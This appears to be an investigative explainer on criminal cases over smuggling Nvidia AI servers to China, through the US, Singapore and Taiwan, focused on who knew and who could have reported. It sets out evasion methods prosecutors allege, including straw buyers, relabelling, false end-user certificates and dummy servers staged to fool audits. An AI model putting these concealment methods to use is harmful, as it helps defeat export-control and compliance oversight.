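Covering Katy, a Houston-area news site, describes one of the shipments. On 12 November 2024 Hsu travelled to North Carolina to inspect the chips, then sent paperwork that called them "Computer Servers". The chips left for Singapore on 25 November and continued to Hong Kong without a licence. The people who held the chips in North Carolina therefore met the exporter and knew what he had come to see. But they may not have seen his paperwork, and without it they would have had little to report.

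Prosecutors have also charged Benlin Yuan, 58, and Fanyue Gong, 43. Yuan is the chief executive of a Virginia IT services company owned by a large Beijing firm, according to the Justice Department. Gong owns a technology company in New York. Prosecutors allege that each man conspired independently with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. If that is right, Yuan and Gong may have had little to do with each other. Either could have exposed his own dealings and his contacts in Hong Kong, but perhaps not the other man.

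Gong's alleged side of the business took a lot of manual work. Straw purchasers, who pose as the customer while buying for someone else, obtained the chips by saying they were for users in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. The chips then went to several American warehouses, where people working for Gong replaced Nvidia's labels with ones naming a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The export papers described the contents as generic computer parts.

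A worker who does this can see that something is wrong even if nobody has mentioned China. He may not know that export licences exist, and may assume the new label is ordinary rebranding. But he could tell an investigator the warehouse's address, who gave the orders and what was really in the boxes, which is more than BIS could learn from the electronic filing.

Yuan allegedly helped to recruit private inspectors to check the relabelled chips for the Hong Kong logistics company. He also allegedly agreed to tell them not to say that the goods were going to China. If he did tell them, each inspector learned the destination, had reason to wonder why it was secret, and became a potential witness.

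| Party | Part in the scheme | Charged? | Knew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global | Exported chips under false papers | Pleaded guilty | Admitted |
| Benlin Yuan | Recruited inspectors; helped with the handling and storage of another export | Charged; denies guilt | Alleged |
| Fanyue Gong | Had chips relabelled and prepared for export | Charged; denies guilt | Alleged |
| Employees of a Hong Kong logistics company | Worked with Yuan and Gong | Unnamed | Alleged |
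| Employees of a Chinese AI company | Worked with Yuan and Gong | Unnamed | Alleged |
| Straw purchasers and other intermediaries | Obtained the chips | Unnamed | Alleged for some, unclear for others |
| Sellers of the chips | Supplied the straw purchasers | Unnamed | Deceived, on the prosecutors' account |
| Warehouses and relabelling workers | Stored and disguised the chips | Unnamed | Unclear |
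| Private inspectors | Checked the relabelled chips | Unnamed | Unclear |
| Yuan's company and its Beijing parent | Employed Yuan | Unnamed | Unclear |
| Senders of more than $50 million from China | Funded Hsu's purchases | Unnamed | Unclear |

Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta on 24 February 2025, the earliest intervention that Covering Katy reports. This was a kind of border check, but agents rarely open a box at random, and the stop alone does not show whether they were acting on a tip, the export filing or an existing investigation. Losing the chips did not end the scheme, since the conduct in Hsu's plea continued until May.

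Yuan allegedly took part in several conversations about giving US authorities false information on the final customer. Either officials were already asking questions or the group expected them to. Either way, if the prosecutors' account is right, the people in those conversations had an obvious opportunity to come forward.

Commerce Department agents signed the complaints against both men. The complaint against Yuan (Justice Department, 2025) is dated 28 November 2025, and the one against Gong (Justice Department, *Criminal Complaint*, 2025) followed on 2 December. Both give 1 November 2023 as the start of the alleged offence, almost a year before Hsu's first shipments. So at least some of those involved had allegedly begun the offence more than a year before the Atlanta stop.

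Hsu may have helped the investigators. A court unsealed his plea only on 8 December, after agents had arrested Yuan and Gong. Prosecutors often keep a plea secret while a defendant gives them information about others, but they also do it to avoid alerting suspects, so the timing is at most weak evidence that he cooperated. If he did, the timing would fit his having talked after he was caught, which wouldn't explain how the authorities found him.

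Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney for the Southern District of Texas, announced that the authorities had "shut down" the network, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). The same day, the White House said it would allow sales of H200s to China. The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, noted that many of the smuggled chips were H200s. The policy change does not undo the offence, because Hsu shipped the chips without a licence and lied about them.

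The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026 and left him free on bond until then. He faced up to ten years in prison, and his company faced a fine of up to twice what it had gained. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston, according to The Wire China. Gong faces up to ten years in prison and Yuan up to 20. The Wire China also reports that court documents have since identified the Chinese company that wanted many of the chips.

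### Zheng, Kelly and English

In March 2026, prosecutors in Georgia brought a case over a scheme that never shipped any chips. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York State and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta began looking in May 2023 for servers to send to China through Thailand. They twice tried and failed to buy from a California hardware company, which prosecutors call Company-1.

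The larger attempt came in October 2023. English, claiming to act for a Thai company, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, or roughly $227,000 each. Six hundred of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. He signed a certificate stating that the servers were not destined for China or any other country under the stricter rules. In January 2024 he transferred more than $20 million as part payment. The charges do not include the source of that money.

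The order began to fail when English asked Company-1 to include Zheng and Kelly in emails about its upcoming compliance review, in effect revealing Zheng's involvement to the seller. Company-1 replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the supposed Thai buyer was on the list of recipients. It added that US companies could not sell to businesses with headquarters in China.

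In early February the chip's manufacturer, Company-2, did its own review and couldn't verify the end user in Thailand. The sale never went through. In April 2024 English returned to Company-1 on behalf of another Thai company and asked for 500 servers, with another signed certificate. That order also failed.

Prosecutors have not named either company. *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, in the IT reseller trade magazine CRN, reports that the servers contained Nvidia processors, which would make Company-2 Nvidia. It also identifies Supermicro as the likely Company-1. If so, this is good evidence for Nvidia's claim that its checks can work, at least for an order of $170 million. The check was also fairly simple. Someone tried to confirm that the customer existed as described, and that stopped the sale.

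| Party | Part in the scheme | Charged? | Knew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley Yi Zheng | Contact for the Chinese market | Charged | Alleged |
| Matthew Kelly | Looked for partners | Charged | Alleged |
| Tommy Shad English | Placed the orders and signed the certificates | Charged | Alleged |
| Zheng's China-based company | Appeared in the emails that worried Company-1 | Unnamed | Unclear |
| Two Thai companies | Supposed buyers | Unnamed, uncharged | Unclear |
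| Company-1 | Took the orders and part payment | Unnamed, uncharged | Deceived, then suspicious |
| Company-2 | Made the chips and tried to verify the buyer | Unnamed, uncharged | Deceived, then suspicious |
| People whom Kelly approached | Possible partners | Unnamed, uncharged | Some told about China, by Kelly's account |
| Intended buyers in China | Would have received the servers | Unnamed, uncharged | Unclear |

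Turning down a suspicious order is different from reporting it. By February 2024 Company-1 had a customer with an unexplained Chinese partner and a Thai buyer whom nobody could verify. Two months later the same man returned with a different Thai buyer. Company-1 then had enough to report to BIS. Prosecutors do not say whether either company reported anything, or how the investigation began. Steven Schrank of Homeland Security Investigations, one of the four agencies on the case, praised the partnership between law enforcement, industry and foreign counterparts. This suggests that companies helped at some stage, but they may only have handed over emails when asked.

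Other people had also heard about the plan. In March 2024, according to the charges, Kelly drafted a message seeking new partners and sent it to Zheng for comment. Kelly wrote that the group had customers in China, that China was "a banned country for distribution" and that each order made millions of dollars in profit. The draft invited the reader to find customers or act as a "pass through partner" for buyers in China.

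Zheng replied 28 minutes later, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." He warned that mentioning it would draw the US government's attention. Kelly answered that he had already told other people much the same thing. Zheng thought this was safe as long as they "just talk about it", because nobody could use a conversation as evidence against them.

He was probably wrong about that, since anyone who hears an offer like Kelly's can testify to it. A potential partner who turned him down would also have been an unusually good informant, with no profits to lose, little or no guilt of his own, and knowledge of the destination, the method and at least one name. The charges do not identify anyone who received the offer, so there is no way to tell whether any of them called the authorities.

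The messages are the strongest published evidence. In a group chat called "GPU Partnership", Kelly passed on a request for more details about English's company, its customers and its revenue. English replied that he wasn't going to break his back over it and added, "I fake these weeks ago." A month later, Zheng told the group what the chips were worth in China. Prosecutors say only that they obtained the texts through the investigation, so they could have come from a seized phone or from someone in the chat.

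Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, two days after a court in Georgia issued the complaints, and the government asked a judge to hold him without bail. Kelly and English surrendered on 25 March, more than two years after Company-1 noticed something odd. The law presumes all three innocent.

### Earthmade Computer

Greg Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a company in the City of Industry, east of Los Angeles. According to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), a grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, and agents arrested him two days later. Prosecutors say Lui and others bought the servers in 2023 and 2024 by giving US manufacturers false documents about who would use them. They say the servers went to Malaysia and Singapore, and freight forwarders then moved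 them to China.

The indictment details one order, according to STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026). In January 2024 Lui emailed a co-conspirator that a Malaysian transshipment company wanted 70 servers. The email included a compliance form in which the Malaysian company acknowledged that US rules barred it from sending the servers on to restricted destinations. Later that month Lui ordered 27 servers from a US manufacturer for $7.614 million. He and a co-conspirator shipped them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur.

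These servers contained H100s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The price works out to $282,000 a server. At that price, the alleged $300 million would have bought about 1,064 servers, or about 8,500 H100s at the usual eight per server. The real mix was different, because Lui is also accused of exporting the older A100. The indictment's dollar figure also may not reflect what he paid the manufacturers.

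The order for 27 servers was about 2.5 per cent of the alleged total. At that size, Earthmade would have needed around 40 orders, each with a purchase order, a declared end user and a packing list that might have exposed the scheme. Larger orders would have meant fewer documents but attracted more attention from the manufacturer.

| Party | Part in the scheme | Charged? | Knew? |
|---|---|---|---|
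| Greg Lui | Ordered and exported the servers | Charged | Alleged |
| Earthmade Computer | Bought the servers and received the money | Named, uncharged | Alleged, through Lui |
| Co-conspirators | Helped with orders and shipping; one wrote to a Malaysian official | Unnamed | Alleged |
| US manufacturers | Sold the servers | Unnamed, uncharged | Deceived, on the prosecutors' account |
| Malaysian transshipment company | Asked for 70 servers and acknowledged the US rules | Unnamed | Unclear |
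| Two Malaysian shipping companies | Paid Earthmade more than $176 million | Unnamed | Unclear |
| Freight forwarders | Moved servers to Malaysia and Singapore and on to China | Unnamed | Unclear |
| China-based buyer | Received the 27 servers | Unnamed | Unclear |

Unlike Hsu's papers, the packing list for this order described the goods accurately, as 27 servers with controlled processors that could not go to China without a licence. Any forwarder that read the list before booking the next leg to China could have asked to see the licence and reported the shipment when there was none.

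The payments were odd too. Between January and October 2024, two Malaysian shipping companies sent Earthmade more than $176 million, though shipping companies don't usually buy the goods they carry. These two must have been passing on somebody else's money, and their accountants presumably knew whose. The accountants were not necessarily knowing participants, because they may never have seen the end-user documents that the manufacturers received.

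In March 2024 one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators emailed a Malaysian official and acknowledged that all 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. Taken at face value, the email means that a knowing participant gave the authorities the central fact of the scheme two and a half years before the indictment. But the co-conspirator may have been answering an official's question rather than volunteering the information, and someone who thought the onward shipment was legal in Malaysia might have seen no harm in describing it. Malaysia did not require a permit for exports of these chips until July 2025.

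The published accounts do not show what the official did with the information, or whether American investigators got the email from Malaysia or found it later in someone's mailbox. The shipping companies kept paying Earthmade for another seven months, so the email did not stop the business at once. The indictment also draws on bank records. The FBI thanked partners in government and the private sector for their help, but did not name them or say whether one of them had started the case.

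Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's counterintelligence division, said Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government. The account of the 27 servers mentions only a buyer based in China, so Rozhavsky's broader claim will need separate proof. Lui faces one count each of smuggling, conspiring to violate export controls and conspiring to launder money. The day after his arrest, the court file listed no lawyer for him, and the Los Angeles Times could not reach him for comment.

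## The Singapore server case and its anonymous tip

Prosecutors have not explained what first drew their attention to the scheme in any of the five American cases. Singapore's government has been more open. On 3 March 2025, K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, disclosed that someone had anonymously told the authorities that servers were going to Malaysia, and possibly on to an unknown destination, and that they might contain Nvidia chips. He said the tip had not come from "any country or sovereign entity" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs*, 2025).

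The Straits Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* instead says the case came to light after a US investigation into DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. The US investigation did come first, but Shanmugam was in a better position to know where the lead came from. His ministry repeated in November 2026 that no country had asked for the investigation in Singapore. The link to DeepSeek is also poorly supported. The broadcaster CNA reported it without identifying a source, and Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore.

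### From the raids to the latest charges

The police and Singapore Customs opened their investigation in February 2025 (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, 2026). On 26 February they raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records (Singapore Police Force, *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation*, 2025). They were then investigating 22 individuals and companies. The raids came quickly, less than four weeks after the investigation opened, but nobody has published the date of the tip, so the authorities may have received it some time before they began investigating.

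Prosecutors charged three of the nine the next day. They accused Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, two executives of a Singaporean technology group called Aperia, of conspiring to defraud a server supplier in 2024 by falsely promising that the servers would go only to the authorised end user. The third man, a Chinese national called Li Ming, allegedly told a supplier in 2023 that a company named Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user.

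A week later prosecutors added a charge against each man and named the suppliers as Dell and Supermicro. Li's new charge concerned access to a bank account that he allegedly used to move money for Luxuriate Your Life. By then investigators had 42 phones and computers to examine and had asked banks for statements, according to Chua (2025) in *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers that likely contained Nvidia chips*. On 13 March prosecutors told the court that the case involved US$390 million in transactions, according to Free Malaysia Today's *S'pore says server fraud involves US$390mil of transactions* (2025).

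The next charge came more than a year later, on 2 April 2026. Prosecutors accused Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of Aperia International, of joining Wei and Woon in deceiving Dell between November 2023 and February 2025, the month of the raids.

In July, prosecutors charged Lim and Woon with money laundering and further fraud, added a charge of fraudulent trading against Li, and charged four companies: Aperia International, Aperia Cloud Services (II), A-Speed Infotech and Luxuriate Your Life. They also named the Taiwanese manufacturer Asus as a third deceived supplier, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026). Wei received nine more charges on 6 July, bringing his total to 11. He allegedly spent more than S$38 million (about US$29 million) of criminal proceeds on a house near Adam Road, bought between July and October 2024. The police value the house at about S$55 million and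 have barred its sale.

Wei and the three Aperia companies are contesting every charge. In a statement quoted in Alkhatib's *Nvidia chips case* (2026), their lawyers said the transactions had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions, and asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account. The US rules did keep changing in those years. That might excuse a company for misjudging whether it needed a licence, but it would less easily explain a false statement about who was going to run the servers. Woon, Lim and Li had not disclosed their pleas by early July, according to *Σιγκαπούρη*, on the Greek news site Reporter.gr.

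The most recent charges date from 13 November 2026. Prosecutors accused Shi Bingzhe, 34, who sat on Superphi's board and was also NJ Global Financial's chief operating officer. Between them, these firms allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, and Shi faces one charge per transaction, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The court set bail at S$300,000 and ordered electronic monitoring, over the objection of his lawyer, who said Shi was cooperating. He and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. Prosecutors have now charged five people and six companies, and all the accusations remain unproven.

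### The parties

The table uses the same terms as those for the American cases.

| Party | Part in the scheme | Charged? | Knew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive of the Aperia group | Charged; denies guilt | Alleged |
| Aaron Woon | Head of sales | Charged | Alleged |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer | Charged | Alleged |
| Aperia International, Aperia Cloud Services (II), A-Speed Infotech | Bought servers; one or another was the declared end user | Charged; deny guilt | Alleged, through their officers |
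| Li Ming | Controlled Luxuriate Your Life | Charged | Alleged |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Declared end user in a separate purchase | Charged | Alleged, through Li |
| Nominee shareholder | Held shares in one of the companies on someone else's behalf | Unnamed | Unclear |
| Dell, Supermicro and Asus | Sold the servers | Not accused | Deceived, on the prosecutors' account |
| Shi Bingzhe, Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Acquired 917 servers from Aperia International | Charged | Allegedly had reason to believe that the servers came from a fraud |
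| Recipients in Malaysia | Took delivery | Unnamed | Unclear |
| Final users | Unknown | Unnamed | Unclear |

The charges appear to describe two schemes. Li allegedly lied to Supermicro twice in November 2023, saying that he worked for Luxuriate Your Life and that the company would keep the servers and lease them out. Prosecutors have not publicly accused him of working with Wei, Woon or Lim. The $390 million covers the whole case, so each scheme's share is unclear.

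Each alleged scheme has few known insiders. At Aperia, the known insiders ran the company, its sales and its finances, and together they could have placed and paid for an order without explaining it to anyone below them. But prosecutors tend to charge senior people, so junior staff may have understood more than the charge sheets show.

The people around Li may have been even closer to one another. At the hearing in March 2025, a prosecutor said investigators had learned of a close association between Li, his wife and a nominee shareholder, and warned that Li might collude with others if released. His lawyer objected that investigators were holding him for their own convenience, but the judge kept him in custody for another eight days. Neither the wife nor the shareholder faces a publicly reported charge, and either may have known nothing about any servers. If they did know, people this close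 are unlikely to have decided independently whether to call the police.

### Where the servers went

The servers' route is known only as far as Malaysia. In March 2025, Shanmugam said the servers probably contained items subject to US export controls, and that his officials were trying to find out whether Malaysia was the final destination. Singapore asked the Malaysian and US authorities for information.

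Malaysia was also checking whether anyone had broken its own laws, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore adds charges for duo held in server fraud case* (2025). Singapore's later statements on the case mention no Malaysian finding. There may have been little to charge, because Malaysia only began requiring permits for AI chips in July 2025, after the alleged offences ended in February. A Malaysian firm that forwarded the servers in 2024 would not have needed one.

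The inquiry has also had trouble getting evidence from the United States. The police wanted information from Supermicro to compare with buyers' declarations in Singapore. The Ministry of Home Affairs said the company gave "limited cooperation", in a statement that dealt mainly with the related inquiry into Megaspeed. Singapore raised the matter with US officials in July 2025 and several more times from September, and reported in November 2026 that it had still received little. Supermicro, whose co-founder faces the smuggling charges in New York, maintains that it cooperated (Prior, 2026, *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's Cooperation Claims*).

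The contents of the servers are uncertain. The 917 servers that went to Superphi and NJ Global Financial were worth more than $100 million, or more than $109,000 each on average. The H100 servers in the Earthmade order cost $282,000 each. If the Singapore figure is close to the real price, many of the 917 probably held weaker processors.

### Why the charge is fraud

Singapore enforces export controls that groups of countries have agreed on, but not those that a single country imposes, as its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament in February 2025. The US imposed its chip rules on its own, so sending an H100 server from Singapore to Malaysia is not a crime in Singapore merely because the exporter expects it to end up in China.

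Lying to Dell to get the server can be a crime under section 424B of the Penal Code, which covers fraud by false representation and carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors are using that section, and for Wei, Woon and Lim they combine it with section 120B, on criminal conspiracy. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud By False Representation* (2026), Lim is accused of dishonestly telling Dell's Singapore branch, together with the others, that Aperia International would be the end user when it would not.

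On this approach, the important event is a statement made in Singapore. Shanmugam similarly said that a false representation in Singapore about the final destination would break Singapore's law. Prosecutors have to show that the statement was false, but they don't have to find a server in a Chinese data centre. The alleged sales to Superphi and NJ Global Financial may help them, because a company that sold 917 servers to two other firms was presumably not going to run those servers itself, wherever they went next.

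The charge also depends on what the supplier knew. If a salesman at Dell had known who the real customer was, defence lawyers could argue that nobody deceived the company. Prosecutors therefore have a reason to want the suppliers' emails and compliance forms, and Supermicro's alleged reluctance is a bigger problem than it would be in a case about customs papers.

Laundering laws can also apply to goods obtained by fraud. If Aperia obtained the servers by deception, both the servers and the money from selling them are proceeds of crime, and a later buyer can be guilty of laundering without having lied to anyone. The police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers came from Aperia's fraud. Each of his 41 charges carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to S$500,000.

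### Reporting a scheme in Singapore

An informant in Singapore can contact the police, whose Commercial Affairs Department runs the server investigation, through a hotline or an online form called i-Witness. In a 2025 notice about an unrelated scam, *Three men to be charged for their suspected involvement in government official impersonation*, the Singapore Police Force promised to keep all such information "strictly confidential".

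An informant in Singapore only has to show that a buyer lied to its supplier about who would use the servers, which is different from what BIS would want. An accountant at a reseller could do that with two documents, the end-user statement and the resale invoice, without understanding American licensing. A forwarder who knows only that crates went on to China has a weaker report to make in Singapore, because the onward shipment isn't the offence. The police would still have to find out what the buyer had promised.

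Confidentiality helps an honest employee more than a conspirator. Someone who signed a false end-user statement and then reported it would be admitting to an offence with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The police statement on Lim's charge includes no offer of a reward or of leniency (immunity or a lighter penalty for a participant who reports the others). Reporting to Singapore might not protect a participant from prosecution in the United States either, since Shanmugam said his government would support American investigations if the servers contained controlled items. An informant who stays anonymous will also find it hard to ask for leniency later in return for the tip.

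### Who could have sent the tip

The public knows only the gist of the tip and that no government sent it. Officials have not said when it arrived, which agency received it, whether it named Aperia or Luxuriate Your Life, or whether documents came with it. They may not know who wrote it. The informant may have known about only one of the two alleged schemes, and investigators may have found the other themselves.

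The tip shows that a report can start a large case in Singapore. Unless the sender was one of the conspirators, it is not evidence that conspirators there report each other.

The message as officials relayed it was tentative. The servers "might" contain Nvidia chips and were "possibly" going somewhere else after Malaysia. The caution may have been the officials' own. If it was the informant's, it would suit a person who had seen one part of the route, and several kinds of people had that view:

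- **Staff at the buying companies** could see servers leave that their employer had promised to run. Export to Malaysia would not by itself prove a lie, because a Singaporean cloud company can rent space in a Malaysian data centre. An employee would also need some sign that another firm was taking the machines over.
- **The suppliers' sales teams** knew what the buyer had promised. They might have become suspicious if a request for repairs came from an unexpected country, or if a new customer kept ordering more than it could plausibly use. They also earned their living from the orders, which is a reason to stay quiet and, for anyone who did speak, a reason to do it anonymously.
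- **Freight forwarders** handled the journey to Malaysia and may have heard where the crates were going next. They would not normally have seen the end-user statement.
- **Banks** could see large sums arriving and, in Wei's case, a very expensive house being paid for, but not what was in the crates. A bank would usually report its suspicions formally and under its own name, though a single employee could still have made a private call.

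People outside the transactions could also have known enough. A rival reseller might have wondered how Aperia was getting so many servers, and a technician at a Malaysian data centre might have watched them arrive and leave again. Nothing Singapore has published makes any of these candidates more likely than the others.

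## Insiders at the makers: the Supermicro and Taiwan cases

In the Singapore case, prosecutors treat Supermicro as the victim of customers who lied about who would run its servers. Two indictments from 2026 accuse insiders at the makers of helping with this kind of lie. In New York, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro. In Keelung, Taiwan, prosecutors charged two sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan branch and a manager at Nvidia's. One defendant in New York has pleaded guilty and one in Keelung has confessed. The claims here about the other defendants are allegations.

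### United States v. Liaw, Chang and Sun

A federal court in Manhattan unsealed the New York indictment on 19 March 2026, and agents arrested two of the three defendants in California the same day. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71, co-founded Supermicro in 1993 and is a close confidant of its chief executive, Charles Liang, according to Fortune (2026). He sat on the board and ran business development. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, was a general manager in the Taiwan office and is a fugitive.

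The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. Prosecutors call this company "Company-1", but it is unrelated to the Californian Company-1 in the Georgia case. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes, and they went on to China.

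Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, which was about 5% of Supermicro's revenue in that period, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At $282,000 each, the price in the Earthmade order, that would be about 1,800 servers. The real number was probably lower, since some contained the newer B200. The AI diffusion rule was due to take effect on 15 May, which may explain the hurry, though prosecutors did not make that connection in their announcement.

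Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identifies it as a Bangkok company central to Thailand's national AI effort and lists the Chinese technology group Alibaba among several suspected customers. Bloomberg cites unnamed sources for both claims, and the Department of Justice named no Chinese customer when it announced the charges.

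| Party | Part in the scheme | Charged? | Knew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wally Liaw | Directed Company-1's orders; worked to lift holds on shipments | Charged; denies guilt | Alleged |
| Steven Chang | Directed orders; managed the audits | Charged; fugitive | Alleged |
| Willy Sun | Broker; staged dummy servers | Pleaded guilty | Admitted |
| Company-1 and its executives | Placed the orders; helped to prepare false papers | Unnamed | Alleged |
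| "Broker-1" | Staged dummy servers with Sun | Unnamed | Alleged |
| Other brokers | Dealt with the customers in China | Unnamed | Alleged |
| Shipping and logistics company | Repacked the servers in unmarked boxes | Unnamed | Unclear |
| Makers and movers of the dummies | Supplied thousands of replicas | Unnamed | Unclear |
| "Friendly" auditor | Took part in the review of Company-1 | Unnamed | Unclear |
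| Supermicro's compliance team | Held shipments and ordered audits | Not accused | Deceived, on the prosecutors' account |
| Buyers in China | Received the servers | Unnamed | Unclear |

Prosecutors describe the brokers as a "rotating cast", so the number of people who knew about the plan probably grew over the two years. The brokers, the defendants and Company-1 used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to hide the plan from the compliance team. A broker who dropped out could have kept the messages on his phone as evidence.

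### The holds, the audits and the dummy servers

Supermicro's compliance team put holds on Company-1's shipments and started audits as the purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds removed. Liaw was a founder and board member, which may have made this easier.

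The group also allegedly produced false lease agreements to suggest that Company-1 had enough data centre space for what it was buying. It would have had little reason to do this unless someone was likely to ask for a lease, so the compliance team was probably asking the right question. Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. The auditor may have agreed to overlook problems, or Chang may just have expected them to be lenient.

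Supermicro carried out one of these audits in August 2025, about three months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly left for China. To pass inspection, the defendants allegedly filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of non-working dummy servers. An auditor who counted boxes and read serial numbers would have found roughly what he expected, though switching on one machine would have exposed the dummies.

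The AI servers were supposedly still in a warehouse months after delivery. Even if they had been real, this would have looked odd, because a company that had spent billions of dollars on them would normally want them running. The auditors might have accepted that a data centre was late, but the delay still gave them reason to ask when the building would be ready and to call its owner.

Before the Commerce Department made its own end-use check in December 2025, Sun and Broker-1 allegedly took some of the same dummies out of their boxes. They allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, stuck these on the dummies and boxes, and repacked the dummies in Supermicro's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded the work, and the Department of Justice has published stills. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, citing Reuters, says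 the indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the visit.

Prosecutors describe the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection but do not say whether it worked. They obtained the indictment about three months later, which is quick for a case of this size, so officials may already have been suspicious before the inspection.

### Who else could have reported it

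The compliance team had the best early opportunity to expose the scheme. By the time Liaw and Chang, two senior colleagues, were pressing the team to lift the holds on shipments, its members knew that the customer's orders were growing unusually fast and had doubts about where the servers would run. Together with the pressure, that would have been enough for a useful report to BIS, even without proof of diversion. Reporting would also have meant accusing a founder who was close to the chief executive. The Department of Justice mentions no such report.

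The people who repacked the servers saw them moved from branded boxes to blank ones, and whoever arranged the next shipment had an address in China. They may never have seen Company-1's promise to keep the servers, but they could have told an investigator that the servers were being shipped onward, which was the one fact the compliance team lacked.

The dummies required still more people, because someone had to make or supply thousands of replicas and move them into warehouses. A supplier might have believed that ten replicas were for a trade fair or a training centre, but an order for thousands needed a better explanation. If the building on a false lease was real, its owner could also have said that Company-1 had not rented that much space.

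Anyone with access to the cameras, such as a security guard, could have seen two men using a hair dryer to move serial number labels, and could have found that strange without knowing anything about chips. Prosecutors have not said how or when they got the footage, or what started the investigation, though former Commerce officials claim that frustrated BIS investigators took leads on Supermicro to the FBI.

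### Supermicro's account and Sun's plea

Supermicro (2026) said on the day of the arrests that it had just learned of the indictment and was not a defendant. It put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Its shares fell about 12 per cent in after-hours trading.

A week later Liang told the company's stakeholders that he was "deeply saddened and shocked" and that the accused had deceived the company too. By then Liaw had resigned from the board, and Supermicro had cut ties with all three men and appointed an acting chief compliance officer. In April the independent directors announced an investigation of the alleged conduct and the trade compliance programme, with help from the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consultancy AlixPartners.

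Supermicro reported in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* says this statement followed an independent review. It does not cover Liaw, who had already left, or more junior employees. The company says it is cooperating with the US investigation.

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* attributes the news to newly unsealed court documents. Sun admitted conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. He also admitted obstructing justice, which was not among the charges announced in March. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and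 Chang has not appeared in court.

Sun's plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no scheme. It is weaker evidence about Liaw's part, because press reports of the plea do not say whether Sun implicated him. The court set Sun's sentencing for 8 September 2027, so prosecutors have plenty of time to call him as a witness before then. If he testifies, he will have turned against the others after his arrest, when keeping quiet could no longer protect him.

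### The Keelung indictment

The Taiwanese case is smaller, and prosecutors have described each person's part more fully. They announced the charges on 24 August 2026. Eight people face charges of breach of trust and forgery over the servers, and a ninth faces a charge in a related case about missing money (Taipei Times (2026)), so news reports count either eight or nine defendants. Another suspect is on the run.

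To buy servers with B300 chips in Taiwan, a customer had to be on a whitelist kept by Nvidia, declare who would use the machines and promise not to resell them. For an order of eight or more, sales and technical staff from both Nvidia and Supermicro also had to visit the site. *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, describes in detail how the defendants allegedly got around these requirements.

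The Taiwan scheme began in February 2025 with two men surnamed Chen at Flying Tiger Technology, a server dealer. One ran the company and is now the fugitive, while the other was its president. They allegedly planned to control a company in Japan to obscure the trail between Taiwan and China. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), they also got Flying Tiger onto the whitelist, but prosecutors have not disclosed how.

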